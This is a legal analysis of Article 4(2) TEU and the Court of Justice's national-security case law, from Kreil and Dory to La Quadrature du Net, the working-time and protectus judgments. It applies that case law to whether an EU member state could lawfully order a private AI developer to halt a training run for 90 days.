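# National security under Article 4(2) TEU and whether an EU member state could order a private AI developer to stop

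## What does Article 4(2) TEU say, and when does EU law bind a member state?

Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) requires the European Union to respect its member states' national identities and their essential functions as states. It ends with the words "national security remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The TEU is one of the two treaties on which the 27-member Union is founded. The other, the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU), contains most of the working rules, including those for the common market. The Court of Justice in Luxembourg has the final say on what both treaties mean.

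The Court of Justice has read the last sentence of Article 4(2) more narrowly than several governments, which have taken it to exempt whatever they do for security from EU law. Since 2020 the Court has held that a state cannot avoid EU law merely by invoking national security when its measure regulates private companies. The scope of that reading would determine whether a government could order a private AI developer to stop work without justifying the order under any EU rule.

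### The clause and where it came from

Article 4(2) has three parts. The first requires the Union to respect the equality of the member states and their national identities, above all their basic political and constitutional structures. The second requires it to respect their essential state functions, including territorial integrity, law and order, and national security. The third, which begins "In particular", provides that national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

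A member state can plead national identity in defence of a law, and the Court can weigh that plea. Boková (2022), in *Exploring the Concept of Essential State Functions*, describes how Luxembourg used an earlier version of the identity clause to defend a law that allowed only its own nationals to become notaries. The Court accepted that protecting national identity was a legitimate interest, but ruled against Luxembourg because it could protect that interest without excluding the nationals of all other member states.

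Essential state functions are harder to define. The examples in Article 4(2) are not exhaustive, and in a Romanian case about foster parents the Court counted the protection of minors among the essential functions of the state, though it was interpreting a directive on working time, not Article 4(2). The distinction between essential functions and national identity is also unclear. The working group that prepared an early version of the clause listed national defence and the organisation of the armed forces as elements of national identity. When Poland and Hungary later refused to take in asylum seekers under an EU relocation scheme, they relied on their essential functions, and the Court's adviser responded with case law on national identity. Boková obtained Poland's written defence in that dispute, in which the Polish government argued that national security includes "cultural security".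 If each government alone decided what national security covers, little would prevent such a broad interpretation.

All of the clause except the sentence on sole responsibility comes from the Constitutional Treaty, which the governments signed in 2004 and French and Dutch voters rejected in 2005. In June 2007 the national leaders agreed instructions for its replacement, the Lisbon Treaty, which took effect in December 2009. These instructions, the Council of the European Union's *IGC 2007 Mandate* (2007), kept the 2004 wording and added the sentence on sole responsibility at the end. They also added a provision that lets the states organise cooperation between their national security departments among themselves and under their own responsibility.

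Britain, then a member, had wanted the sentence. In a White Paper, the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *The Reform Treaty* (2007), the government told Parliament that it had secured an "exemption for national security from the scope of the Treaty". In the next sentence it called the same text an important clarification. An exemption takes a matter out of the Treaty, while a clarification leaves the law as it was. The word "remains" fits a clarification better, since it implies that the states were keeping something they already had. The White Paper is also weak evidence of what 27 governments agreed, because it is one government's account to its own Parliament of how it held its red lines. But it does show that the broad reading existed from the start.

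### Conferred powers, primacy and the Court

The Union has only the powers that its members have given it, a principle called conferral. Under Article 4(1) TEU, all other powers stay with the states. The states have kept their power over national security, but they may still have to respect EU rules when they use it. For example, they gave the Union a share of the power over the internal market, so EU rules on trade between member states still apply when a government blocks that trade for security reasons.

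Where EU law applies and a national rule conflicts with it, EU law prevails. The Court developed this principle, called primacy, in its judgments, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office described it as firmly established by the time Britain joined in 1973. The drafters of 2007 chose to recall it in a declaration rather than write it into the TEU. Primacy also applies in security cases. Matevžič (2026), in *Bukla (C-26/25)*, treats a recent ruling on Hungarian immigration cases as the latest reinforcement of primacy. In those cases the authorities act on classified opinions from the security agencies, and the foreigners concerned do not learn why the state considers them a threat. Because primacy only resolves conflicts between EU and national law, it has no effect outside the scope of EU law, meaning the range of situations that EU rules govern.

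Most of the case law on Article 4(2) reaches the Court through a preliminary ruling. A person or company sues in a national court, the national judge meets a question of EU law, pauses the case and sends the question to Luxembourg. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-354/24* (2026), sets out the division of labour in a press release about an Estonian telecoms company that wanted to use Huawei equipment. The Court interprets EU law and does not decide the dispute. The national court decides it, in line with the ruling, and the ruling also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. (The European Commission can also sue a state directly, as it did over the Luxembourg notaries.)

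Before the judges rule, one of the Court's Advocates General may publish an Opinion, an independent proposal on how to decide the case. In the Estonian dispute, Advocate General Ćapeta delivered hers on 19 March 2026, and the judges then began their deliberations. An Opinion does not bind the judges, and only their judgment states the law, but an Opinion can be a good guide to the arguments and often to the result.

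### Exclusion and derogation

A government can defend a security measure against a challenge under EU law in two ways. It can argue for an exclusion, which means that the measure lies outside EU law altogether. If that argument succeeds, no EU test applies, however harsh or clumsy the measure. Alternatively, it can accept that EU law applies and rely on a derogation, which is a permission to depart from a particular rule. The government must then satisfy a court that the measure really serves the permitted aim and is proportionate, meaning that it is suitable, goes no further than necessary and does not burden people excessively.

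Two cases about the German army show how much the difference matters. In 1996 Tanja Kreil, who had trained in electronics, applied to maintain weapon electronics in the Bundeswehr. The army rejected her because German law let women serve only in its medical and music services. Germany argued that defence was in principle outside Community law (the name for most of EU law before 2009), and that in any case the EU directive on equal treatment at work allowed exceptions that covered the ban.

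In *Tanja Kreil and Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2000), the Court of Justice first rejected the argument that the matter fell outside Community law. It agreed that states decide how to organise their armed forces, but not that all such decisions therefore escape Community law. The Treaty provided for public security exceptions in a handful of articles dealing with exceptional and clearly defined cases. The Court thought that reading a general security exception into the Treaty might undermine the binding force and uniform application of the law. Germany therefore had to justify the ban, which the Court found disproportionate. National authorities had some discretion over what security required, but the ban covered almost every military post, when the directive allowed exceptions only for specific activities. The need to handle weapons did not justify the ban either, because women in the medical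 and music services already received basic weapons training.

Alexander Dory then tried to use Kreil's success to challenge Germany's conscription of men only. He argued that since women could now serve under arms, there was no objective reason to exempt them from compulsory service. Conscription delayed men's careers, so it looked like unequal treatment in access to work. In *Alexander Dory v Federal Republic of Germany* (2003), the Court of Justice held that Community law did not apply to Germany's decision to defend itself partly by conscription, because that was a choice of military organisation. The delay to men's careers was an inevitable consequence of that choice and did not bring it within the scope of Community law. The Court therefore did not consider whether the difference in treatment was justified.

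Both cases involved the same country, army and security interest. Because the Court treated conscription as an exclusion from EU law rather than a derogation, Germany did not have to show that it needed to conscript only men. Showing this would probably have been awkward after it had lost to Kreil.

The cases differ in the kind of measure involved. The rule that stopped Kreil decided who could hold a job, and a directive governed access to jobs. Conscription affected jobs only as a side effect of a decision on how to defend the country. The distinction is narrow, and a lawyer could argue about which side a new measure falls on. In both judgments, which predate the sentence on sole responsibility, the Court accepted that some security choices lie outside EU law but refused to place all of them there.

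A government acting outside the scope of EU law must still comply with its national constitution and the European Convention on Human Rights, a separate treaty with its own court in Strasbourg. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance*, an article in the journal European Papers, notes that the Strasbourg court also reviews national security measures, though it may give governments more room when it judges whether they are proportionate.

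### The freedoms, the Charter and public security

The EU rules most likely to matter for a company are the internal-market rules. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) guarantees the free movement of goods, services, capital and workers between member states, and the right of people and companies to establish themselves in another member state. An AI developer that sells access to its models abroad is mainly exercising the freedom to provide services. If it runs a subsidiary in another member state, it relies on the freedom of establishment, and its foreign investors rely on the free movement of capital. Article 36 TFEU allows restrictions on trade in goods for reasons of public security, as long as they are not arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism, and the other freedoms have comparable exceptions. These exceptions are derogations, so a state that relies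 on one must justify doing so. Where the EU has replaced national rules with exhaustive common ones (harmonisation), a state can no longer rely on the Treaty's general exceptions. It must find its justification in the EU legislation itself, which for AI is chiefly the AI Act of 2024.

The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights adds rights such as the freedom to conduct a business, the right to property and access to a court. It binds member states only when they implement EU law, so it does not apply if an exclusion takes the state's action outside EU law.

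Public security, the ground named in Article 36, covers a state's internal and external security. National security is narrower and concerns threats to the foundations of the state and society. The two are hard to separate in practice. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* notes that the Court has described public security in terms of the survival of the population and even military interests, and that fighting terrorism counts as both public and national security. A government can therefore often describe the same danger either way, and it has an obvious reason to choose national security, which might take the matter outside EU law.

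### A 90-day halt order

Suppose a member state's government learns something alarming about an AI model that a private company on its territory is building. Citing national security, it orders the company to stop the training run (the long computation that produces the model) and to keep the model offline for 90 days. The company sells its AI models to customers across the EU and has no defence contract. This is a halt order, meaning a binding national instruction to a private developer to stop training, running or releasing a model.

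The company's sales across the EU give the case the cross-border element that the free-movement rules normally require. If the company were building the model for the army, the government could present the order as a decision about its own defence, much closer to conscription. The 90-day limit makes the order easier to defend as proportionate than an open-ended ban, though 90 days can be a long time in this industry.

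The company would challenge the order in a national court and argue that the order restricts its freedom to provide services. The government would invoke Article 4(2). The national judge would then have to decide whether EU law applied, and could refer that question to the EU Court of Justice.

No such order has come before the Court of Justice, so any answer has to be reasoned from cases about other things. The army cases are only partly useful. The government would want to compare its order to conscription, but it is not organising armed forces. The company would want to compare itself to Kreil, but she could rely on a directive that plainly covered access to the job she wanted, and the parties would dispute whether any EU rule covers a halt order as plainly. The closest precedents also concern private companies. In those cases, governments citing national security required telephone and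 internet providers to store their customers' data or hand it over.

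## What did the Court decide in Privacy International and La Quadrature du Net?

On 6 October 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) gave two judgments on telecoms data laws that governments had defended on national security grounds. *Privacy International* (C-623/17) came from Britain. *La Quadrature du Net* (C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18) combined two French cases with a Belgian one. The Court applied EU law in both, but it let states do more to protect national security than it had previously allowed for fighting crime.

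The laws covered traffic and location data, which shows who contacted whom, when, for how long, on what device and from where, but not what anyone said or wrote. The Court considered this data no less sensitive than the content, because an official with enough of it can build a profile of a person's private life.

### The British, French and Belgian laws

The dispute began with *Tele2 Sverige and Watson* (2016), in which the Court held that states could not make providers retain everybody's traffic and location data to fight crime. According to the CJEU's press release *The Court of Justice confirms that EU law precludes national legislation requiring…* (2020), some governments feared that this had deprived them of a tool they needed for national security as well as for policing. Because Tele2 was about crime, national security was the obvious ground for resisting it.

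In Britain, section 94 of the Telecommunications Act 1984 let a minister give telecoms companies directions in the interests of national security. Under these directions, companies passed traffic and location data in bulk to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, and MI5, the domestic security service. The public learned of the practice only in 2015. Privacy International, a London campaign group, then sued in the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints against Britain's intelligence agencies.

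The agencies pooled the data and searched it automatically for unknown threats, so they wanted everybody's data, not just suspects'. The Tribunal thought this technique essential to national security and feared that the conditions in Tele2 would frustrate it. It also noted that the companies didn't have to store anything beyond what they kept for their own business, because the agencies stored the data themselves. It asked the Court of Justice whether, given Article 4(2), EU law applied to the directions at all.

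France and Belgium left the data with the companies. French law required operators and hosting companies to keep it for a year. It also let the intelligence services collect certain people's data in real time and make operators scan traffic on their networks for patterns that might point to terrorism. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights association, and several non-profit internet providers challenged these rules before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. The Belgian law, passed in May 2016, also set a 12-month retention period. Its challengers in the Belgian Constitutional Court included the French- and German-speaking bar association, two human rights leagues and Académie Fiscale, an association of tax professionals.

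### What the governments argued

Nine governments wanted to keep *La Quadrature du Net* out of EU law: the British, Cypriot, Czech, Estonian, French, Hungarian, Irish, Polish and Swedish (paragraph 89). They argued that intelligence services maintain public order and protect internal security and territorial integrity, that these functions belong exclusively to the member states because they are essential state functions, and that the last sentence of Article 4(2) confirms this.

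On this argument, the purpose of a law determines whether EU law applies. If a state makes a company hand over data so that its intelligence service can look for terrorists, the company is merely helping with a state activity. It would not matter that the company is private, or that an EU directive normally governs how it handles customer data.

### The Court's reasoning, step by step

The Court started with the text of the ePrivacy Directive of 2002, the EU law that protects the confidentiality of electronic communications. The directive generally requires providers to erase traffic data or make it anonymous once they no longer need it to carry a communication or send a bill. If the directive applies, a law that makes providers keep all traffic data for a year conflicts with this requirement.

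Two provisions define the directive's scope (paragraphs 91 to 93). Article 1(3) excludes "activities of the State" in areas such as public security, defence, state security and criminal law. The Court read this as referring to activities of states and their authorities that are unrelated to the fields in which private individuals are active. Article 3 applies the directive to the processing of personal data in connection with public communications services, and the Court read it as regulating the activities of providers.

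The Court based its main argument on Article 15(1) (paragraphs 94 to 98). That article lets states pass laws restricting the directive's rights and duties, for purposes that include national security, if the restriction is necessary, appropriate and proportionate. The Court reasoned that this permission presupposes that such laws fall within the directive's scope. If all national security laws fell outside it, states would need no permission to pass them, and the conditions would never apply to them.

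The purposes listed in Article 15(1) also overlap heavily with the fields that Article 1(3) excludes. If a law's purpose were enough to exclude it, Article 1(3) would exclude nearly everything that Article 15(1) was written to control. The Court therefore made the exclusion depend on who acts. A state that makes a provider retain data or give the authorities access to it is regulating a private activity, because the provider has to process the data. The same reasoning applied to the British scheme, even though the agencies stored the data, because the companies transmitted it and transmission is also a form of processing.

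The Court turned to Article 4(2) only in paragraph 99. It accepted that states define their essential security interests and choose the measures that protect their internal and external security. But it held that "the mere fact" that a state has adopted a measure to protect national security "cannot render EU law inapplicable" or free the state from complying with it. The Court called this settled case law and cited three judgments, about Britain's refusal to admit a man, the printing of Austrian passports and the relocation of asylum seekers.

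That paragraph is the Court's entire answer to the governments' main argument on the scope of EU law. The Court did not analyse the words "sole responsibility" or consider why the governments added them in 2007, so the paragraph offers little to persuade a reader who thinks the addition must have changed something. The Court treated the directive much more carefully, and concluded in paragraph 104 that the French and Belgian retention duties fell within its scope.

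### The airline passenger data judgment of 2006

The governments could cite a good precedent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States required airlines flying to, from or over its territory to give its customs authorities access to passenger records. The European Commission decided that the American authorities would protect the data adequately, and the Council approved an agreement with the United States. The European Parliament challenged both decisions, and the Court annulled them on 30 May 2006 in *Parliament v Council and Commission* (C-317/04 and C-318/04).

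The Commission had based its decision on the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which did not cover processing that concerned public security, defence or state security. The Court accepted that airlines first collect the data to sell tickets, an ordinary commercial activity. But it held that the transfer to the American authorities fell outside the directive because it served public security within a framework that public authorities had set up, even though private companies had collected the data and arranged the transfer.

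This looks much like the governments' argument in 2020. In both, a private company holds data for commercial reasons, the authorities want it for security, and their purpose determines how the transfer is classified. In paragraphs 100 to 102, the Court avoided this result by comparing the wording of the two directives. The 1995 directive excluded processing that concerned security, whoever carried it out, whereas the ePrivacy Directive excludes activities of the state, so a court applying it must consider who is processing the data.

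For this comparison the Court relied on the *Opinion of Advocate General Campos Sánchez-Bordona* (2020), which had proposed limiting the exclusion to security activities that public authorities carry out themselves, without requiring private parties to cooperate. The Court added that the 1995 directive was no longer in force. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which replaced it in 2018, exempts the police and other competent authorities when they process data to fight crime or protect public security, but it still covers private parties that process data for the same purposes.

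The distinction is defensible because the texts differ. It also meant that the Court did not have to call the 2006 judgment wrong. A government could still cite that judgment if an EU law excluded a whole subject from its scope, regardless of who acts.

### Measures that a state carries out itself

Under paragraph 103, by contrast, the ePrivacy Directive does not apply where a state interferes with confidential communications directly, without imposing processing duties on providers. The people concerned must then rely on national law and the European Convention on Human Rights, and in some cases on a separate EU directive on police data processing.

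Suppose an intelligence service wants the traffic passing through a cable. The ePrivacy Directive applies if the service orders the operator to copy and deliver the data, but not if it taps the cable with its own equipment, even though users may lose just as much privacy. Whether the directive applies therefore depends on whether the state compels a company to help, and has little to do with how intrusive the surveillance is.

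The 2020 judgments are also harder to apply when the state buys its tools from private firms. *National Security and New Forms of Surveillance* calls the scope of EU law in this field "unclear and convoluted", and notes that governments increasingly obtain spyware and data-mining tools from technology companies. Spyware lets an agency take information straight from a phone without ordering a telecoms provider to do anything. The seller is also a private company, but it is selling a tool to the state rather than obeying an order to process customers' data, and the judgments deal only with such orders.

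### Does the reasoning depend on the ePrivacy Directive?

The distinction between private duties and state activities comes from the ePrivacy Directive, as the Court's treatment of the 2006 judgment makes fairly clear. The Court held that Article 1(3) of that directive requires a court to ask who is acting, whereas the 1995 directive did not. A company's transfer of customer data for security purposes could therefore fall within the ePrivacy Directive but outside the 1995 directive. The Court did not hold that every duty imposed on a private company falls within EU law.

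The Court extended its approach to the GDPR. According to the CJEU's press release, the GDPR also rules out a general duty on hosting companies and providers of access to online services to retain personal data. Like the ePrivacy Directive, the GDPR lets states restrict people's rights for national security and other purposes, on conditions (Article 23). The extension therefore shows that the Court's argument works for more than one EU law, but it doesn't show that the argument would work without an EU law to apply.

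However, the directive's wording could not have decided the case without the reasoning in paragraph 99, because the EU treaties rank above directives. If Article 4(2) had reserved every national security measure to the states, the EU legislature could not have used Article 15(1) to bring some of them under EU law. The Court would have had to read the directive more narrowly or strike part of it down. Paragraph 99 covers any national measure and EU law as a whole, and the three judgments it cites do not concern telecoms data.

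Under paragraph 99, a government cannot escape an EU rule just by pointing to a measure's national security purpose. The paragraph does not itself create a rule that a government could break, so a claimant must first find an EU provision that covers the measure. The words "mere fact" also leave room for a government to argue that something besides the purpose takes the measure outside EU law. In *Dory*, the conscription case, the deciding factor was Germany's choice about how to organise its own defence, and paragraph 99 does not overrule that judgment.

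The company therefore could not challenge the 90-day halt order simply by citing *La Quadrature du Net* and saying that EU law always covers private companies. It would have to start from the freedom to provide services or another EU rule. Much like the ePrivacy Directive, the Treaty freedoms set a general rule and allow restrictions on stated grounds. In *Kreil* the Court had already inferred from the Treaty's specific public security exceptions that it contained no general public security exception. That inference and paragraph 99 would give the company a strong argument that the government's purpose does not settle whether EU law applies.

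A government could argue that the exceptions to the Treaty freedoms, which mention public security rather than national security, were never meant to cover threats to the state's foundations. Article 15(1), by contrast, expressly mentions national security, so the EU legislature plainly meant to control laws made for that purpose. The government's argument is probably weak, since public security already includes a state's internal and external security, and it would be odd if the gravest threats freed a government from the conditions that apply to lesser ones. But the Court would lack the express reference to national security that made its task easy in 2020.

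The government would also struggle to call the halt order its own activity, because the order restricts what a private company may do with its computers. The situation would be closer to paragraph 103 if the state's own cyber agency broke in and disabled the model. Even then, the Court defined only the limit of EU rules on communications data in that paragraph and did not decide whether the Treaty freedoms apply.

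### The definition of national security

After deciding that the directive applied, the Court considered what it allowed. National security is one of the grounds in Article 15(1), but the Court had not yet examined it in its case law on the directive. Paragraph 135 begins with the member states' sole responsibility for national security under Article 4(2) and then describes what that responsibility covers.

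The Court described national security as a state's primary interest in safeguarding its own essential functions and society's fundamental interests. This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country's fundamental constitutional, political, economic or social structures, in particular activities that directly threaten society, the population or the state itself, such as terrorism.

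The Court's definition includes threats to economic and social structures, so the danger need not be military or come from a foreign power. But the structures must be fundamental and the destabilisation serious. To rely on "cultural security", for instance, Poland would have to show much more than its government's dislike of social change.

In paragraph 136, the Court ranks national security above the other purposes in Article 15(1), including public security and the fight against serious crime. Threats to national security differ in their nature and particular seriousness from the general risk of tensions or disturbances, even serious ones, that affect public security. They can therefore justify more serious interferences with fundamental rights. The Court used Article 4(2) to explain why national security weighs more when a judge balances it against those rights, not to remove the balancing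 altogether, as the governments had wanted.

In 2020 the Court left states to identify their own security interests but kept for itself the power to define "national security", the ground on which states can use the strongest powers. There is some tension between this and the rule that national security is each state's sole responsibility, since one might expect that rule to let each state define the term. Groussot and Petursson (2024) describe a continuing battle between national courts and the Court of Justice over who controls the concepts of national security, public security and public order.

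The Court maintained this distinction between serious crime and national security in a case about the Irish police, which arose from a murder conviction that rested partly on phone data. In the CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2022), it refused to treat even particularly serious crime like a threat to national security. It held that a genuine and present or foreseeable threat requires sufficiently concrete circumstances, and that the permanent risk of somebody committing a serious crime does not meet that standard.

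### What the states won

In *Tele2* the Court objected that general retention covers people with no connection, even a remote one, to any crime. But in paragraph 137 of *La Quadrature du Net*, it held that if a state has sufficiently solid grounds for believing that it faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, the threat itself can establish the connection. The state may then order providers to retain the traffic and location data of all their users.

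The order must last no longer than strictly necessary. The state may renew it if the threat persists, but each order must cover a foreseeable period, and retention must not become systematic. A court or an independent administrative body must be able to give a binding decision on whether the threat exists and whether the state has respected the safeguards.

The Court also set out what states could do in other situations, accepting weaker justifications for less intrusive measures. The CJEU's press release lists the following measures.

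| What a state may require or allow | When | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| General retention of traffic and location data | Serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable | Strictly necessary period, renewable; binding review |
| Automated analysis of all users' data | The same kind of threat | Binding review |
| Targeted retention of traffic and location data | Serious crime or serious threats to public security | Selection by group of people or by area, on objective and non-discriminatory grounds; strictly necessary period |
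| General retention of the IP addresses from which communications come | Serious crime or serious threats to public security | Strictly necessary period |
| General retention of users' civil identity | Crime in general | No specific time limit |
| Expedited retention of data that providers already hold | Serious crimes or attacks on national security that are established or reasonably suspected | Only data needed to shed light on them |
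| Real-time collection of traffic and location data | Valid reason to suspect a person of involvement in terrorism | Prior binding review, or prompt review in urgent cases |

Privacy International won more clearly than the French and Belgian challengers did. The Court held that the directive rules out general and indiscriminate transmission of traffic and location data to intelligence agencies, even for national security, and it stated no exception for a limited period. The British directions gave the agencies all of this data from the start, including the data of people with no link to any threat, whereas under a retention order the provider keeps the data and the state can put conditions on each request for access.

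The Court held that a national judge who finds a general retention law incompatible with the directive may not keep it in force temporarily. National law still governs whether prosecutors can use evidence from unlawfully retained data, but criminal courts must disregard such evidence if the accused cannot comment on it effectively.

Privacy advocates were unhappy with the concessions. Tzanou and Karyda, in *Privacy International and Quadrature du Net*, ask in their subtitle whether the judgments took one step forward and two steps back. Berthélémy and Lund (2026), in *Advocate General rolls out the red carpet for Commission's mass data retention*, argue that in 2020 the Court started to give in to certain governments. They write for two digital rights groups, EDRi and IT-Pol Denmark, so one would expect them to dislike any general retention, but they have a good example. Retention for national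 security has in practice become permanent in France and Denmark, although the Court arguably meant it to be exceptional. If a government can always point to a terrorist threat, a time limit that it can renew may restrain it very little. (The Conseil d'État accepted the French threat as serious enough when the case returned to Paris.)

### The retention rules in December 2026

The Court has since relaxed the rules for IP addresses and may do the same for other data. EDRi's *CJEU saved the HADOPI* (2025) notes that the full court decided a French case about online copyright infringement on 30 April 2024. The Court allowed general retention of IP addresses to fight even minor offences, provided that companies keep them strictly separate from other data. The next case, *Académie Fiscale* (C-661/24), concerns the law that Belgium adopted in 2022 after its Constitutional Court annulled much of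 its 2016 law. The disputed provisions cover fraud, malicious use of networks and network security. In his Opinion of 3 September 2026, which the CJEU's *Retention of electronic communications data* (2026) summarises, Advocate General Maciej Szpunar proposed extending the copyright ruling's approach to all traffic and location data. States could then require general retention for any purpose in the ePrivacy Directive, if companies stored the categories of data so separately that nobody could combine them into a picture of a user's private life. He would still reject the Belgian rules, because they require no such separation and let providers decide some of what they keep and for how long. The judges have not yet ruled, and on 20 November 2026 Berthélémy and Lund were still urging them not to follow him.

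Even if they follow him, governments will gain a wider derogation, not an exclusion, because he assumes that the directive governs the duties placed on providers. Agence Europe's *Most Member States want new EU legislative framework on retention of personal*… reports a note in which the Danish Presidency of the Council found that most states now favour new common EU rules on retention, with safeguards against abuse.

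## Does the rule hold outside surveillance, and what stays with the states alone?

The rule that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable holds well beyond telecoms data. It is older than the 2020 judgments, and the three judgments that the Court cited for it in *La Quadrature du Net* concerned border control, public procurement and asylum. Since 2020 the Court has applied it to soldiers' working hours, a parliamentary inquiry and a company's security clearance. The states keep a much narrower area for themselves, and most of it concerns what they do with their own agencies and armed forces.

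### The three judgments behind the 2020 statement

ZZ, whom the courts identified only by initials, had French and Algerian nationality, a British wife and eight children. He lived lawfully in Britain from 1990 to 2005. In August 2005, after he had left for Algeria, the Home Secretary cancelled his right of residence. When he tried to return in September 2006, Britain refused him entry on grounds of public security. A specialist tribunal dismissed his appeal because it was satisfied that he had been involved with the Armed Islamic Group, an Algerian militant network, in 1995 and 1996. It gave its main reasons in a closed judgment that he could not read.

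The English Court of Appeal asked Luxembourg how much the government had to tell him. Italy, which took part in the case, objected that the Court of Justice had no business answering, because Article 4(2) TEU and Article 346 TFEU left state security to the states alone. In *ZZ v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2013), the Court rejected this in a single sentence of paragraph 38: the mere fact that a decision concerns state security cannot make EU law inapplicable. An EU directive of 2004 lets states exclude citizens of other member states on public security grounds, subject to conditions about notice and appeal. Britain had used that permission and could not then disown the conditions. (The Court went on to hold that ZZ must at least learn the essence of the case against him.)

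In *ZZ* the Court based its sentence on state security on a 2009 judgment about customs duties that Italy had not paid on imported defence equipment. That dispute arose under the pre-Lisbon treaties, which did not contain the words "sole responsibility", so the judgment could not have settled what they mean. The Court applied the old formula even though a government had invoked the new words, and it did not discuss whether they made any difference.

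In *Commission v Austria* (2018), Austria's federal authorities had hired Österreichische Staatsdruckerei, the former state printing house, to print passports, driving licences and other official documents without inviting other companies to bid. By then the printer was a private company listed on the Vienna Stock Exchange, according to Agence Europe's *Austria referred to Court for procurement breaches* (2015). EU procurement law normally requires a competitive tender for such contracts, but it has exceptions for secret contracts and for a state's essential security interests.

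Austria's security argument had some basis, since a forged or stolen passport can do real damage. In her Opinion in *Commission v Austria* (2017), Advocate General Kokott began by accepting that official documents like passports must be made with special care. Austria said that it had to protect secret information, guarantee that the documents were genuine and secure their supply. Sanchez-Graells, in *AG Kokott Advocates Restrictive Interpretation of Security-Based Derogations of EU Procurement Law*, reports the Commission's reply that Austria could have run a tender that only specialised and properly supervised printers could win.

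The Court agreed with the Commission, for reasons Sanchez-Graells sets out in *Why call it essential national interest when you mean control*. Austria had to show that it needed the exception and that a tender could not have protected its interests. But it could have used a tender to choose a single printer for all its documents, vetted the bidders, bound the winner to secrecy, and written supervision and guaranteed supply into the contract. Sanchez-Graells concludes that the Court will not accept a security exemption when a state could get the same safeguards with a different supplier. That seems a fair reading, and it explains why Austria lost even though nobody doubted that passports matter to security.

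The relocation judgment concerned a refusal to carry out an EU scheme at all. In September 2015 the Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, adopted two decisions to move asylum seekers from Italy and Greece to other member states. Euronews (2020) reported that states received €6,000 for each person they took. Poland pledged to take 100 people and took none, the Czech Republic pledged to take 50 and took 12, and Hungary pledged none and took none. When the Commission sued, Poland and Hungary argued that Article 72 TFEU, which preserves national responsibility for law and order and internal security, allowed them not to apply the scheme.

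The relocation decisions let a state refuse a particular person on security grounds. According to PILA's *CJEU says Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic violated EU law* (2020), a note from an Irish public-interest law group, the Court gave national authorities wide discretion in judging whether a person was dangerous. But they had to investigate case by case and produce objective, specific evidence, and none of the three governments had done so. The Court also saw no indication that they had to ignore the decisions to protect their essential state functions. According to its press release, *Commission v Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic* (2020), it rejected a second defence that the relocation mechanism did not work properly. The ruling had little immediate effect because the decisions had lapsed by then, as the blog EU Law Analysis (2020) points out.

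Unlike in the telecoms cases, the state in these three cases was not imposing duties on a private company. Britain was controlling its border, Austria was buying documents, and three governments were refusing to admit people. The rule therefore does not depend on the ePrivacy Directive's distinction between the activities of states and those of providers, so a government defending a halt order could not confine the rule to the telecoms sector.

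The precedents are also less useful to a company because each concerned detailed EU legislation that covered the state's conduct and included its own provisions for security. A government could correctly say that the cases show only that a state must follow an EU rule that plainly applies to it.

### Soldiers, a parliamentary inquiry and a security clearance

The rule's hardest test since 2020 has been a case about soldiers' working time. B.K., a former non-commissioned officer in Slovenia, had to do guard duty at his barracks for seven days a month, 24 hours a day. Van der Jeught (2022), in *The EU directive on working time and the military*, explains that B.K. actively kept watch for some of this time and only had to be available for the rest. B.K. wanted the army to pay him for the stand-by hours as working time. Slovenia's Supreme Court asked whether the EU directive on working time covered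 a soldier's security duties in peacetime at all, given Article 4(2). The French, German and Spanish governments joined Slovenia in submitting arguments.

The Court ruled in July 2021 in its Grand Chamber, the formation of 15 judges that hears its most important cases. It accepted that defending the country's territory and national security are essential functions of the state, and that they are the main task of the armed forces. But as Agence Europe's *Court specifies cases in which the working time directive does not apply* reports, the Court refused to exclude members of the armed forces from the directive entirely and permanently. Instead it asked what the soldier was doing. The directive does not apply to a military activity that:

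- takes place during initial training, an operational exercise or an actual military operation;
- is so specific that the army cannot rotate staff in a way that would satisfy the directive;
- responds to exceptional events so grave that the state must take measures indispensable to the life, health and safety of the community, if those measures would fail under the normal rules on hours; or
- would, if the army had to plan hours or rotate staff for it, inevitably harm actual military operations.

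The Court left it to the Slovenian judges to decide whether B.K.'s guard duty fitted any of these. He gained little from winning on the directive's scope, because the directive does not regulate pay. According to *ECJ 15 July 2021, case C-742/19 (Ministrstvo za obrambo), Working Time* (2021), the directive does not stop a state from paying less for stand-by than for actual work.

Article 4(2) affected the result in *B.K.* more than in any of the other judgments. The Court used it to read the exceptions in EU employment law broadly wherever the normal rules might hinder fighting or preparing to fight. The clause did not decide whether the directive applied to soldiers in general, but a government can gain something from invoking it even when it loses on the scope of EU law.

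*Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde* (C-33/22), decided in January 2024, concerned a different defence, namely that the body involved was a parliament and the subject was a security agency. Austria's lower house had set up a committee to investigate suspected political influence over the country's domestic intelligence service. The committee questioned a police investigator who worked undercover, then published the transcript online with his full name, although he had asked it not to. He complained to the data protection authority, which thought the separation of powers prevented it from supervising parliament.

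The GDPR does not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law, and its preamble gives national security as an example. The Court read this exclusion narrowly, holding that an activity must aim to safeguard national security or belong to the same category. It is not enough that a state body carries out the activity or that only a state can do so. The committee was scrutinising the government, which is not intelligence work even when the scrutiny concerns an intelligence service. If publishing or withholding certain data mattered for national security, Austria could use the restrictions that the GDPR permits, but it would have to legislate for them and justify them.

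In July 2024 the Grand Chamber repeated the rule in paragraph 62 of *protectus* (2024), citing paragraph 50 of the Austrian judgment. Slovakia's security authority had withdrawn a company's clearance to handle Slovak secrets and, as a result, its certificate to handle classified EU information. The Slovak, Estonian and French governments argued that such decisions fell within a power the states had kept. The Court disagreed as to the EU certificate, because a Council decision lays down rules for granting and withdrawing it. Article 4(2) did not exempt Slovakia from those rules.

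The Court reached the opposite result for the Slovak clearance, because no EU act sets general rules on who may see information that a member state has classified. Slovakia was therefore not implementing EU law when it withdrew the clearance, and the Charter did not bind it. The same authority had acted against the same company in a single decision and on the same evidence, but only the EU certificate came under EU law, because it was the one governed by an EU rule.

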